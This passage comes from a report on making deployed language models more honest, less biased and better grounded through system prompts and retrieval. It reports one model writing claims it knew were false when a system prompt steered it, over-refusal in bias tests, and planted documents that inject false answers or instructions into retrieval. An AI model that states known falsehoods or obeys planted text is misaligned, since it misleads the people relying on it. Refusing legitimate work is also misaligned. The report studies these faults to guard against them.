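The problem with drugs also persisted. In June, Anthropic's prompt told Fable 5 not to give doses or drug combinations even to users who said they wanted to reduce harm, and Anthropic said that training the model to make this distinction was a priority. In September, illegal drugs accounted for most of the gap on harmful requests between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 when neither had a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1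 card, reports another slight decline in performance on harmful requests, again mainly those about illegal drugs. In the meantime, the prompt protected users of claude.ai, but not users of products built on the model without it.

For this reason, Anthropic urges developers who use its models in their own software to add comparable safeguards. The advice matters for a service like GOV.UK Chat, whose users may mention suicidal thoughts while asking about benefits. If the prompt covers only GOV.UK guidance and writing style, how the model responds in such a conversation would depend largely on its training.

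Copying Anthropic's prompt once isn't enough, because it changes with the model. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the Fable 5.1 prompt with the one for Fable 5 and found, for example, that Anthropic had dropped a strict rule against bullet points in reports and explanations. Anthropic announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The accompanying guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes "instructions written for earlier models" among the topics that need attention. An instruction that corrected one model's fault may be unnecessary for the next, or make it too cautious.

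### When the prompt asks for falsehoods

A system prompt can also make a model less honest. The MASK benchmark first establishes what a model believes about a question, then pressures it to say otherwise through either the user's message or the system prompt. A model fails only if it contradicts its own belief, so one that is sincerely mistaken counts as honest.

Mythos 5.1 was less honest on MASK than the other Claude models released since the spring. Anthropic used 904 prompts, which kept the margin of error to about three points. It attributes the decline to the model's greater willingness to write false statements when a system prompt steers it towards them, such as claims that the moon landing was fake or that aliens built the pyramids. The model recognised in its reasoning that the claims were false but wrote them anyway, partly because it thought they would do little harm.

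Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than recent Claude models did. The two results may be connected, since a model that follows its deployer's instructions more closely will follow bad ones too, but the tests don't establish this.

Deployers are more likely to include a false claim by mistake than to ask a chatbot to deny the moon landing. For example, a prompt might include the line "Assure users that our information is always up to date", which becomes false when benefit rates change. Comparing two of the model's answers wouldn't catch the error, because both would follow the same instruction. The deployer has to check the factual claims in its prompt whenever the rules change.

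## Experiments with prompts against bias

It is easy to add an instruction not to discriminate to a system prompt, but experiments with such instructions have had mixed results. They have nearly eliminated bias in short questions about stereotypes and in simple decisions about imaginary people, but have failed when models took more realistic hiring tests, marked essays or invented fictional characters. One reason is that a model can avoid bias on a question about stereotypes by answering that nobody can tell, but a model that screens job applicants has to accept or reject them.

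### Ways to prompt against bias

The simplest method is a plain instruction, such as a reminder that discrimination is illegal. A deployer can also put worked examples in the prompt whose answers go against a stereotype, or ask the model to reason about how to avoid bias before it answers. In self-revision, the model answers, checks its answer for bias and writes a new one.

Rewording changes the question itself. The software might replace "nurse" and "engineer" with neutral labels. It might also ask both "Should we accept this applicant?" and "Should we reject this applicant?", since a fair model should answer consistently. Rewording and self-revision usually need more calls to the model than an instruction does.

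### Early success with simple decisions

In 2023, a plain instruction appeared to nearly solve the problem of bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell et al., 2023) tested Claude 2 on 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, a visa or a job offer. Varying only the person's age, sex and race produced 9,450 questions. A "yes" always benefited the person.

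They measured discrimination in log odds. If the probability of a "yes" is *p* for one group and *q* for 60-year-old white men, the score is:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

A score of 0 means equal treatment. If *q* is 50%, a score of 1 means that *p* is 73%.

Without any mitigation, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. Two additions to the prompt worked especially well. One told the model that the law forbids discrimination, and the other asked it to imagine the profile with all protected characteristics removed. With either addition, the average score was about 0.15, which is enough to raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 54%.

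A model could also reach a score of 0 by giving everyone the same answer. To rule this out, Tamkin and colleagues compared the decisions before and after the change and found a correlation of about 0.92. The decisions had no right answers, though, so the experiment can't show whether they got better or worse. Rewriting the questions in another style changed the amount of bias about as much as the anti-bias prompts did. Emotional language increased bias, and a formal bulleted list reduced it.

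### Prompting against training

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four prompting techniques with four training techniques. Their main test used the ambiguous questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The Bias-Free Score is the share of answers that don't follow the stereotype:

(counter-stereotyped answers + "unknown" answers) ÷ all answers

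The table shows this score as a percentage. The warning is a plain instruction to beware of bias, and "reasoning" is an instruction to think step by step about avoiding it.

| Model | No mitigation | Warning | Reasoning | Average of four prompts | Average of training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 53 | 83 | 78 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44 | 47 | 87 | 68 | 48 |
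| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 54 | 74 | 62 | 73 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 47 | 57 | 96 | 77 | 49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 61 | 92 | 81 | 44 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 57 | 92 | 80 | – |

Prompting did better on average than training for all six models on which the researchers tried both. The warning alone barely helped Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5, but it worked much better in a second test, which scored the last reply in a five-turn conversation. There it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 66% to 94%.

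Xu and colleagues suggest that prompts work better than training because models prioritize the text in the prompt over what they learned in training. Training has to remove biases scattered across the weights without damaging other knowledge. They cite earlier studies of conflicting information to support this explanation but don't test it themselves.

One of their training results does fit the explanation. They trained a deliberately biased copy of the model and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights, a technique called a task vector. This brought DeepSeek LLM to 94%, higher than any prompt did, but cut its accuracy on a test of everyday cause and effect by 15 percentage points. Llama 3.1 and Mistral each lost 34 points on the same test.

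The comparison doesn't show that prompting beats training in general. Three of the four training methods used short stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentence continuations, which look quite different from the test questions. The fourth, a form of safety training, mostly lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the models more decisive. A developer with better training data might get much better results from training.

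The Bias-Free Score also favours any method that makes a model cautious. The questions named two people and told the model to choose one, so a model that picked at random would score 50%, close to what most of the models scored without mitigation. A prompt can raise the score to 100% by making the model refuse to choose, or by making it always choose against the stereotype. Xu and colleagues left out the BBQ questions whose text gives the answer, so the score doesn't penalise a model that would wrongly refuse to answer them. The best-scoring prompt could therefore cause over-refusal.

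### Two framings of the same question

A model can also look fair under one wording and biased under another. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared BBQ's negative questions, such as who is forgetful, with its neutral and positive ones. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of 28 for the negative questions and −13 for the others. The average is about 7, which understates the bias because the two scores are in opposite directions.

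DeFrame has the model answer a question, restate the question in the opposite framing, write a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and then revise its first answer. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this cut the average bias on BBQ by 93% and the gap between framings by 92%.

DeFrame takes four model calls per question, but a deployer may not need all of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, self-revision alone reduced the bias score on disability questions from 7.0 to 1.5, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. The other steps mattered more for consistency between framings.

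These BBQ results also come only from ambiguous questions. But Lim and colleagues tested decisions about people too, using the questions from the 2023 experiment and versions of them in which "no" was the favourable answer. DeFrame also reduced bias in these decisions. Other prompting methods that had done well on BBQ had inconsistent effects, and sometimes made the decisions more biased. Success on BBQ is therefore a poor guide to how a prompt will affect actual decisions.

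### Hiring with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the clearest failure, after first reproducing the earlier success. Karvonen and Marks gave models job applications, including real CVs, that differed only in the applicant's apparent race or sex. They tested four anti-bias instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In the simple version of the test, the models chose almost equal shares of each group for interview.

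Karvonen and Marks then kept the instructions the same but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

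Asking those three commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gaps. The gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates (for this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone). A deployer could therefore make a prompt unfair by adding a line about selectivity after testing it and finding it fair.

Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Phrases about diversity in Meta's description of its culture might have caused this, but the bias was about as large after the researchers removed them. Deployers shouldn't assume they know which group a model will disadvantage, because an instruction written to protect one group could worsen an existing bias in that group's favour.

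Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the written reasoning never mentioned either.

Anti-bias instructions weren't enough to eliminate the gaps in the realistic tests. Every one of those tests included such an instruction, so it is unclear whether the gaps would have been larger without it.

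### Essays and invented people

Instructions have also not been enough to prevent bias in marking students' work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 answers in standard English, 20 each for mathematics, programming and essays. They then rewrote every answer with grammar errors, in informal language and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The prompt told the models to ignore these differences and mark only the content.

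Llama 3.3 70B still took an average of 1.9 points out of 10 off the informal essays and 1.35 off those with non-native phrasing. Qwen2.5 72B took off 1.2 and 0.9 points, respectively. Mathematics and programming answers lost little or nothing.

Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the debiasing prompt failed, but they never had the essays marked without the instruction, and the penalties might have been larger without it. They also assume that each rewritten essay was as good as the original. That assumption is safe for an equation, but slang can make an argument less precise, and no independent markers checked the essays.

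Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, had models invent people, 20 at a time, and measured how strongly traits such as sex, ethnicity and sexual orientation were linked to occupation, education, social class and interests. Gay, lesbian and bisexual characters, for example, clustered in creative jobs. Telling the models to represent diversity and "avoid stereotypes" produced no significant improvement on any of the 16 links measured.

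This is weak evidence against prompting. The comparison seems to cover only six models, so it could have detected only a fairly consistent improvement. The original prompt also already asked for "diverse" profiles. But the p-values give little sign that the test missed a small improvement. Fourteen of the 16 are above 0.5, and if the test was one-sided, as such high values suggest, the average bias rose slightly on those 14.

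The instruction may also have addressed the wrong problem. The model writes 20 profiles at a time, and it can vary the people in each set while still giving most of the lesbian characters creative jobs. That pattern becomes clear only across thousands of profiles.

### When a pattern of bias survives the prompt

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied whether a model's existing biases persist after prompting. They gave the model sentences that mention two workers and had it decide which one "he" or "she" referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often the model chose a worker in that occupation for one pronoun than for the other.

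On Llama 3 8B, a plain instruction reduced the average difference from 27.8 to 25.8 percentage points. Four versions of self-revision all increased it slightly. A rewording method reduced it to 5.7 points. This method first replaces the loaded words with neutral placeholders, then prompts the model again with the original words.

Worked examples had a moderate effect. A hundred counter-stereotyped examples, weighted toward the occupations with the worst bias, reduced the average difference to 15.1 points, while a hundred stereotyped examples raised it to 30.6. A deployer that picks examples from past cases should therefore check whether they follow a stereotype.

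In these experiments, no prompting strategy stopped bias transfer consistently across models, tasks and groups. The study measured transfer as the correlation between the biases before and after prompting. Neutral placeholders lowered the correlation from 0.98 to 0.69 on Llama 3 8B, but it stayed at 0.88 or above on the other three models.

Correlation measures the pattern of bias, not the amount. Suppose a model's biases for three occupations fall from 40, 20 and −30 points to 4, 2 and −3. The correlation between the two sets is still 1, although 90% of the bias has gone. A prompt can therefore be well worth using even if it fails to stop transfer as Sivakumar and colleagues define it.

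A low correlation can also indicate bias. When the prompt stated that all workers in each occupation were of the less typical sex, the correlation on Llama 3 70B was −0.80, meaning that the model had largely reversed its stereotypes. Some image generators have overcorrected similarly.

### Explaining the disagreement

Realistic detail explains only part of the disagreement. The best evidence that it matters comes from Karvonen and Marks, who kept the models and instructions the same and changed only the context. But Sivakumar and colleagues used sentences as artificial as BBQ's, and most of the prompts they tested still had little effect.

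The outcome measures explain at least as much. The right answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is to decline to choose, and an instruction to be careful leads the model to it. An instruction can't lead the model to the right hiring decision or essay mark in the same way, because the model still has to judge the person or the work. The 2023 experiment is a partial exception, since the model had to answer yes or no and the instructions still worked. However, its profiles were only a paragraph long and stated the person's race and sex openly, so it was clear what to ignore.

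The evidence is mixed on whether instructions work on openly stated traits but fail on indirect clues. Tamkin and colleagues found less bias when only a name suggested race and sex than when the profile stated them, and instructions worked on names in the simple hiring test. Indirect clues seem to matter most when they are hard to separate from what the model is judging, such as writing style in an essay.

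Xu and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that prompting worked better on the larger ones. Yet the large commercial models in the hiring tests still had substantial gaps, and newer models aren't always fairer. On the scale used by Cao and colleagues, where higher scores mean stronger stereotypes, GPT-5 averaged 0.95 and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.68. The models in all these experiments are at least a year old. Current models follow instructions better and may do better on these tests too, but a deployer would have to check.

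### Political even-handedness

Political slant needs a different test, because the model should treat opposing requests equally well rather than give them the same answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting the Republicans'.

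Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures: even-handedness (whether both answers are similarly detailed, helpful and well supported), how often an answer acknowledges opposing views, and how often the model refuses.

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | claude.ai | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | claude.ai | 94% |
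| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

These scores don't show how much a system prompt helps. In the claude.ai prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms, but it also trains Claude to be even-handed. Anthropic says the prompt can make "a substantial difference" but gives no scores for Claude without it. Gemini, which had no system prompt, scored highest.

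A model can also score high on one measure and low on another. Two equally one-sided essays would be even-handed but would acknowledge no opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally even-handed, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A campaign group that wants persuasive speeches would prefer fewer caveats than a public information service would.

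Claude was grading Anthropic's own models, so the company also tried GPT-5 as a grader. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human raters agreed on 85% in a similar test. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that Claude was stricter than GPT-5 when both sides got helpful answers but one was better argued or presented. Because the graders differ in this way, small differences between the top four models mean little.

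The test mainly covers American politics and single replies. Anthropic has published the prompts and grading instructions, so a British service could keep the method and change the topics, for example by asking for the case for and against a cap on benefits. The service could also run the pairs with and without its own system prompt, a comparison the published scores don't include.

### Testing with swapped names

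A deployer can test decisions about people for bias with a counterfactual test, which changes only the applicant's name and compares the results. Economists have long used the same method to study human employers. Suppose a company runs 300 applications through its system twice, once with a name more common among white people and once with a name more common among Black people. The decision changes for 24 applications, 18 times in favour of the white name and 6 times in favour of the Black name.

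The gap in acceptance rates is (18 − 6) ÷ 300, or 4 percentage points. If the names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time, so the gap is probably real. A split of 12 to 12 would give no gap between the groups, but 8% of applicants would still get a different result under another name. The company should also send each application twice with the same name to find out how many of these differences are random variation.

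The hiring experiments show that a realistic test should use the complete prompt from the live system, including the company description and any limit on how many candidates to accept, because adding either can create a gap between groups. The company should also use several names for each group, since a single name may suggest age or social class.

### Removing details and fixing the rubric

Even partly removing personal details can help. In the 2023 experiment, bias fell when the researchers replaced the stated race and sex with a name that only suggested them.

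Other details in a CV can still reveal an applicant's race after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Colleges also differ in prestige, so race may not be the only cause. A deployer that removes names should also test whether swapping colleges or postcodes changes the model's decisions, and remove those details too if they're irrelevant to the decision.

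A deployer who uses the model for marking can ask it to apply specific criteria instead of giving a general impression. Jadhav and colleagues used a rubric with broad levels, such as "perfectly correct and complete". Mathematics and programming answers, which a marker can check step by step, lost few marks for style. This suggests splitting an essay mark into narrower questions, such as whether the essay gives two reasons and answers an objection. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't compare rubrics. A school could compare them by marking standard and informal versions of the same essays with a broad rubric and a specific one.

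A model could also rewrite every essay in standard English before marking, but this can introduce errors. When Xu and colleagues had models reword long conversations to remove bias, 3.8% of the replies no longer fitted the original question.

### Editing activations in an open model

A deployer that runs an open model can also edit its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for text about white people and for otherwise identical text about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, *u*, that represents race inside the model. They did the same for sex. While the model runs, the software changes each activation *v* to:

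*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* · *u* measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves every applicant's activation to that midpoint along the direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In the realistic hiring tests, this kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points for all four open models. It also greatly reduced the bias linked to colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using text that mentioned no colleges. This is the best evidence that the models were inferring race from the college.

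The edit had little effect on general ability in two of the models, but Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The method also needs a separate direction for each characteristic, and the researchers tested only race (Black and white applicants) and gender (men and women). To address age or disability bias, a deployer would have to find those directions and repeat the swap tests.

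## Experiments with retrieval

A prompt can make a model more cautious, but it can't supply this year's earnings limit for Carer's Allowance unless someone has written the limit into it. Retrieval can supply the limit from a current page, without fine-tuning the model on new facts. In experiments, a passage that contains the answer corrects most wrong answers. Passages on the right subject that lack the answer can do harm, because they often make a model more likely to answer anyway.

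### With and without the right document

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 1,000 factual questions from the MIRAGE benchmark. The models got 4–10% right without documents and 82–92% right with passages that contained the answer. Accuracy fell to 20–33% when the passages mixed distractors with limited useful evidence.

The 82–92% is close to the upper limit for models of this size (7 to 14 billion parameters), because the researchers gave them the right passage. A deployed system has to find that passage itself, and that process can fail at several stages.

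### Choosing and splitting the sources

A search can return only what the deployer put in the collection. If the right page is missing, the best outcome is for the model to abstain. If the collection still holds last year's version, the search may well return it, because the old and new pages use nearly the same words. The deployer can delete outdated pages, or store a date with each passage and have ordinary software filter out the old passages.

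Some systems search a small set of trusted sources first and use the open web only if those fail. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built around Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answers from memory and scores its own claims. If the score is below a threshold, the system identifies the question's subject, searches trusted archives on it, discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim against what it found. If the answer fails the check, the system repeats the process with the open web. If that fails too, it apologises instead of answering.

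Another model compared these answers with Llama's answers from memory. It rated the tiered system's answer better on 365 of 586 questions, Llama's better on 65, and the rest as ties. The system did best on questions about who held a post between two dates, winning 84%, but that figure covers only 86 of the 150 questions because the researchers used up their search quota. It won 50% of the general knowledge questions. The experiment shows that retrieval helps a small model with obscure facts, but not that the tiers help, because Haque and colleagues never ran the same system with a single search of all the sources.

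The system also tended to accept false premises. When a question assumed that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup, the search returned reports of his 2022 win and the model confirmed a second win. A benefits service would face the same problem if someone asked "When does my Carer's Allowance bonus arrive?" and no such bonus existed. Haque and colleagues suggest checking the premise before searching.

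The deployer also has to split long pages into passages. A very long passage covers too many subjects to match any question well, while a very short one may separate a rule from its exceptions. GOV.UK Chat splits pages at their headings, which usually keeps a rule together with the sentences that explain it. Repeating the page's title and date at the top of every passage also helps, since a paragraph that begins "You can earn up to this amount" is useless without the name of the benefit and the year. If an exception has its own heading, the system can also retrieve the neighbouring passages.

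### Keyword, vector and hybrid search

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works well for names and form numbers but can miss a page about "caring for another person" when the user writes "looking after mum". Vector search uses an embedding model, which turns each passage and question into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match the two phrases about caring, but may confuse two forms whose descriptions are nearly identical.

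Hybrid search combines the two. Mala, Gezici and Giannotti, in *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, got the best results by rescaling both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 and adding them with fixed weights:

combined score = 0.7 × keyword score + 0.3 × vector score

They then applied a reranker, a slower model that scores each of the top passages together with the question. The reranker can detect, for example, that a passage mentions the right benefit but answers a different question about it. Reranking took about 21 milliseconds per question.

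The retrieval test used about 90,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The researchers measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right paragraphs appear near the top. The best vector methods scored 0.22 and ordinary keyword search 0.28. SPLADE, a keyword method that also adds related words, scored 0.302. Combining SPLADE with vector search also scored 0.302, and reranking raised this to 0.314, so most of the small gain over SPLADE came from the reranker. Two other ways of merging the results did worse than SPLADE alone. Carers' questions contain fewer proper names than HotpotQA's, so giving vector search more weight might work better in a benefits service.

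Mala and colleagues then used 1,200 of the questions to measure how better search affected the answers. They compared the reranked hybrid search with a weaker vector-only search and told the models to say so if the passages were insufficient.

| Model | Search | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Vector | 0.3% | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| | Reranked hybrid | 9.1% | 30.8% | 60.1% |
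| Qwen3 4B | Vector | 37.8% | 9.3% | 52.9% |
| | Reranked hybrid | 49.3% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Vector | 37.9% | 13.4% | 48.7% |
| | Reranked hybrid | 46.3% | 16.7% | 37.0% |

With better search, every model gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Llama gained 2.6 right answers for each additional wrong one and Qwen gained 1.7, while Gemma gained more than three wrong answers for each additional right one. Under the ninefold penalty for errors used earlier for Carer's Allowance, Qwen's score falls from −46 to −95. A deployer that improves its search should therefore re-test its abstention instruction at the same time.

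These are small models, and larger ones may make better use of the extra evidence. The results also varied by test. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 36% to 61% on DROP, which tests reasoning about details in a text, but fell slightly on RAGTruth, which tests how closely answers follow a source.

### Search chosen by type of question

*CAR-RAG* (Petrova, Koriakov and State) adjusts the search to the type of question. The system classifies questions about car repair as factual, causal, diagnostic or comparative. It runs an ordinary vector search and a second search with words such as "why" and "cause" added. The ordinary search gets 80% of the weight for factual questions, and the second search gets 80% for causal questions.

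They tested this with GPT-4o mini on 706 questions from a car-repair forum. Another automated step split each answer into claims and compared them with an answer that the forum's users had endorsed. Graph search, one of the alternatives, looks for links between facts as well as similar text. The last two columns are scores that start with the percentage of supported claims, then subtract the percentage of unverifiable claims and a multiple of the percentage of contradicted claims. The multiple is 2.5, which Petrova and colleagues chose, in one column and 9 in the other.

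| Method | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Score (2.5) | Score (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 30.7% | 15.7% | 53.6% | −62 | −164 |
| Vector search | 78.0% | 8.4% | 13.6% | 43 | −11 |
| Graph search | 65.1% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 17 | −39 |
| CAR-RAG | 73.8% | 6.4% | 19.8% | 38 | −4 |

CAR-RAG made the fewest contradicted claims, but plain vector search scored better under the penalty the researchers chose. CAR-RAG scores better only if a contradicted claim counts more than about five times as much as an unverifiable one, which could be reasonable for advice on brakes. An "unverifiable" claim is one that the forum answer doesn't cover, so some of these claims were probably true. The comparison with no retrieval may also overstate the benefit of all three search methods, because the forum answers are public and a web search could have found them.

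Petrova and colleagues found that accuracy fell with all three search methods as questions got longer, particularly beyond about 20 words. Without retrieval, length made no clear difference. A carer who describes her mother's illness, her own hours and a job offer will easily exceed 20 words. The system could split such a message into several short searches, one for each rule it needs.

### Sufficient context

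When a system with retrieval gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the evidence or the model may have misused it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by whether the retrieved passages are sufficient, meaning that they contain enough information to support a plausible, definite answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if another sentence mentions that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

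Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a model can do it while the system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy is plausibly between about 87% and 96%.

Joren and colleagues used these labels to sort the answers of four models from 2024 to three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, more than half the questions came with insufficient passages. But the models also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, usually giving wrong answers more often than they abstained. Mala and colleagues give an example that better search would not have fixed, in which a small model correctly identified Queen Alexandrine of Denmark but said she was queen of Iceland from 1832 to 1863, before she was born.

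A deployer can use the same labels to decide what to fix. If the retrieved passages were insufficient for 150 of 200 wrong answers, the deployer should improve the document collection and the search. If they were sufficient for 150, it should try using a different model, retrieving fewer distracting passages or checking each claim.

Joren and colleagues also found that adding passages reduced abstention. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. GPT-4o went from 34% to 31%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the passages contained the answer. However, all the models gave many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of relevant-looking text makes a model more confident. The hybrid search results fit this explanation, although neither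 experiment measured confidence directly.

Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers. The leading models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly, mostly from memory. Some of the other correct answers were to questions with only two possible answers, and in some cases a passage supplied one missing link and the model supplied the rest. Losing that many correct answers would be a mistake for a quiz app. Abstaining is still the better rule for a question about Carer's Allowance, because the ninefold penalty means that an answer needs a 90% chance of being right, far above even 62%.

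As a compromise, Joren and colleagues train a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the answering model's stated confidence. The system abstains when the predicted risk of error is too high. This raised the share of its answers that were correct by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. On Musique, adding the label did not help Gemma 2 27B, which got few of those questions right.

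### How many passages

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but the benefit levels off. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, expanding the retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made it sufficient to answer somewhat more questions, but expanding it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. The text beyond 6,000 tokens mostly added distractors and made each answer slower and more expensive.

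Mala and colleagues cite research showing that models often ignore evidence in the middle of a long input. The deployer can put the highest-ranked passages first, but should test this order because the effect of position varies between models. To test it, the deployer can place the passage containing the answer first, then third, then last, and count the correct answers for each position.

### One question with good and bad results

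Suppose, with invented figures, that a carer can earn £200 a week this year without losing her allowance, that the limit last year was £150, and that half of any pension contribution doesn't count as earnings. She asks whether she can accept a job that pays £210 a week, £30 of which would go into a pension. Her earnings would count as £210 − £15 = £195, so she can accept it.

| What the search returns | Likely answer | Do the passages support it? | Is it true? |
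|---|---|---|---|
| This year's limit and the pension rule | Yes, because £195 is under £200 | Yes | Yes |
| This year's limit only | No, because £210 is over £200 | Yes | No |
| Last year's limit and the pension rule | No, because £195 is over £150 | Yes | No |
| A general page with no limit | An abstention, or a limit from memory | No, if it gives a limit | Perhaps |

A model that compares the answer with the passages could catch only the fault that the general page produces. The two false answers in the middle of the table match their sources and would include working links to official guidance. The carer would have relied on them and turned down a job she could have taken. Both might well pass a sufficiency check, because passages can meet the definition of sufficient even when the answer they contain is wrong. The deployer has to prevent these answers earlier, by linking the limit to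 the passages on deductions so that the search returns them together, and by having software exclude passages from earlier tax years.

### Conflicts with memory and planted text

The earnings limit the model learned in training may differ from the one in the retrieved passage. The model should usually use the passage, since the reason for retrieving it is to get up-to-date facts. The deployer can check which limit the model uses by changing the figure in a test copy of the page to an invented one, such as £217. If the model answers with any other figure, it is relying on what it learned in training.

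Telling a model to use only the retrieved documents doesn't reliably stop it from adding other information. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models harmful questions under two instructions. One allowed only the documents, and the other also allowed the model's own knowledge. The models gave nearly the same share of unsafe answers under both, and they often added information that wasn't in the documents even under the stricter instruction.

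A model that relies on retrieved documents will also rely on false ones. Anyone who can edit a wiki, post on a forum or upload a file to the collection can plant a wrong answer, or an instruction addressed to the model. In an experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, adding a Wikipedia page with the answer to a harmful question raised Qwen2.5 7B's correct answers to such questions from 16% to 83%. A page with a false earnings limit could be just as persuasive. The model can't reliably tell an update from a forgery by reading it, but the deployer can control who adds pages, record every change, and keep unapproved sources out of answers about money or health.

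### Checking that citations support the answer

A citation can link to a real page that supports only part of the claim beside it, or contradicts it. Audits have found such citations in commercial legal and news tools.

To check citations, the system splits the draft into separate claims and pairs each one with the passage it cites. A second model then judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If a claim fails, the system can delete it, block the whole answer or start another search. Checking every claim with a large model is expensive, but Haque and colleagues cite a small one, MiniCheck, that matched GPT-4 at this task for a four-hundredth of the cost.

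The deployer should measure both the share of citations that support their claims and the share of all claims that have a supporting citation. If an answer makes ten claims, gives citations for eight, and the cited passages support six, the first figure is 75% and the second is 60%. The deployer should report both because a system could improve the first by citing fewer pages.

The tiered system approved an answer if its claims together scored high enough against the documents (the example threshold was 70), so an answer with a serious error could still pass. On four of the five benchmarks, 14–21% of the claims in its factual answers still lacked support. In a benefits service, every amount, date and eligibility condition should have to pass separately. Even then, the check can't detect a relevant exception that the answer leaves out.

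### Skewed sources and rankings

Retrieval can reduce a model's bias or introduce a new one, depending on the documents. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made models choose between two equally acceptable answers. One set of 200 questions offered a liberal and a conservative statement on a political topic. The other offered a man and a woman from the same occupation, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. The political documents available for retrieval were balanced, but about three-quarters of the biographies described men.

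| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal answers, no documents | 86% | 90% |
| Liberal answers, one document | 65% | 66% |
| Liberal answers, five documents | 63% | 71% |
| Male answers, no documents | 54% | 63% |
| Male answers, one document | 90% | 90% |
| Male answers, five documents | 83% | 74% |

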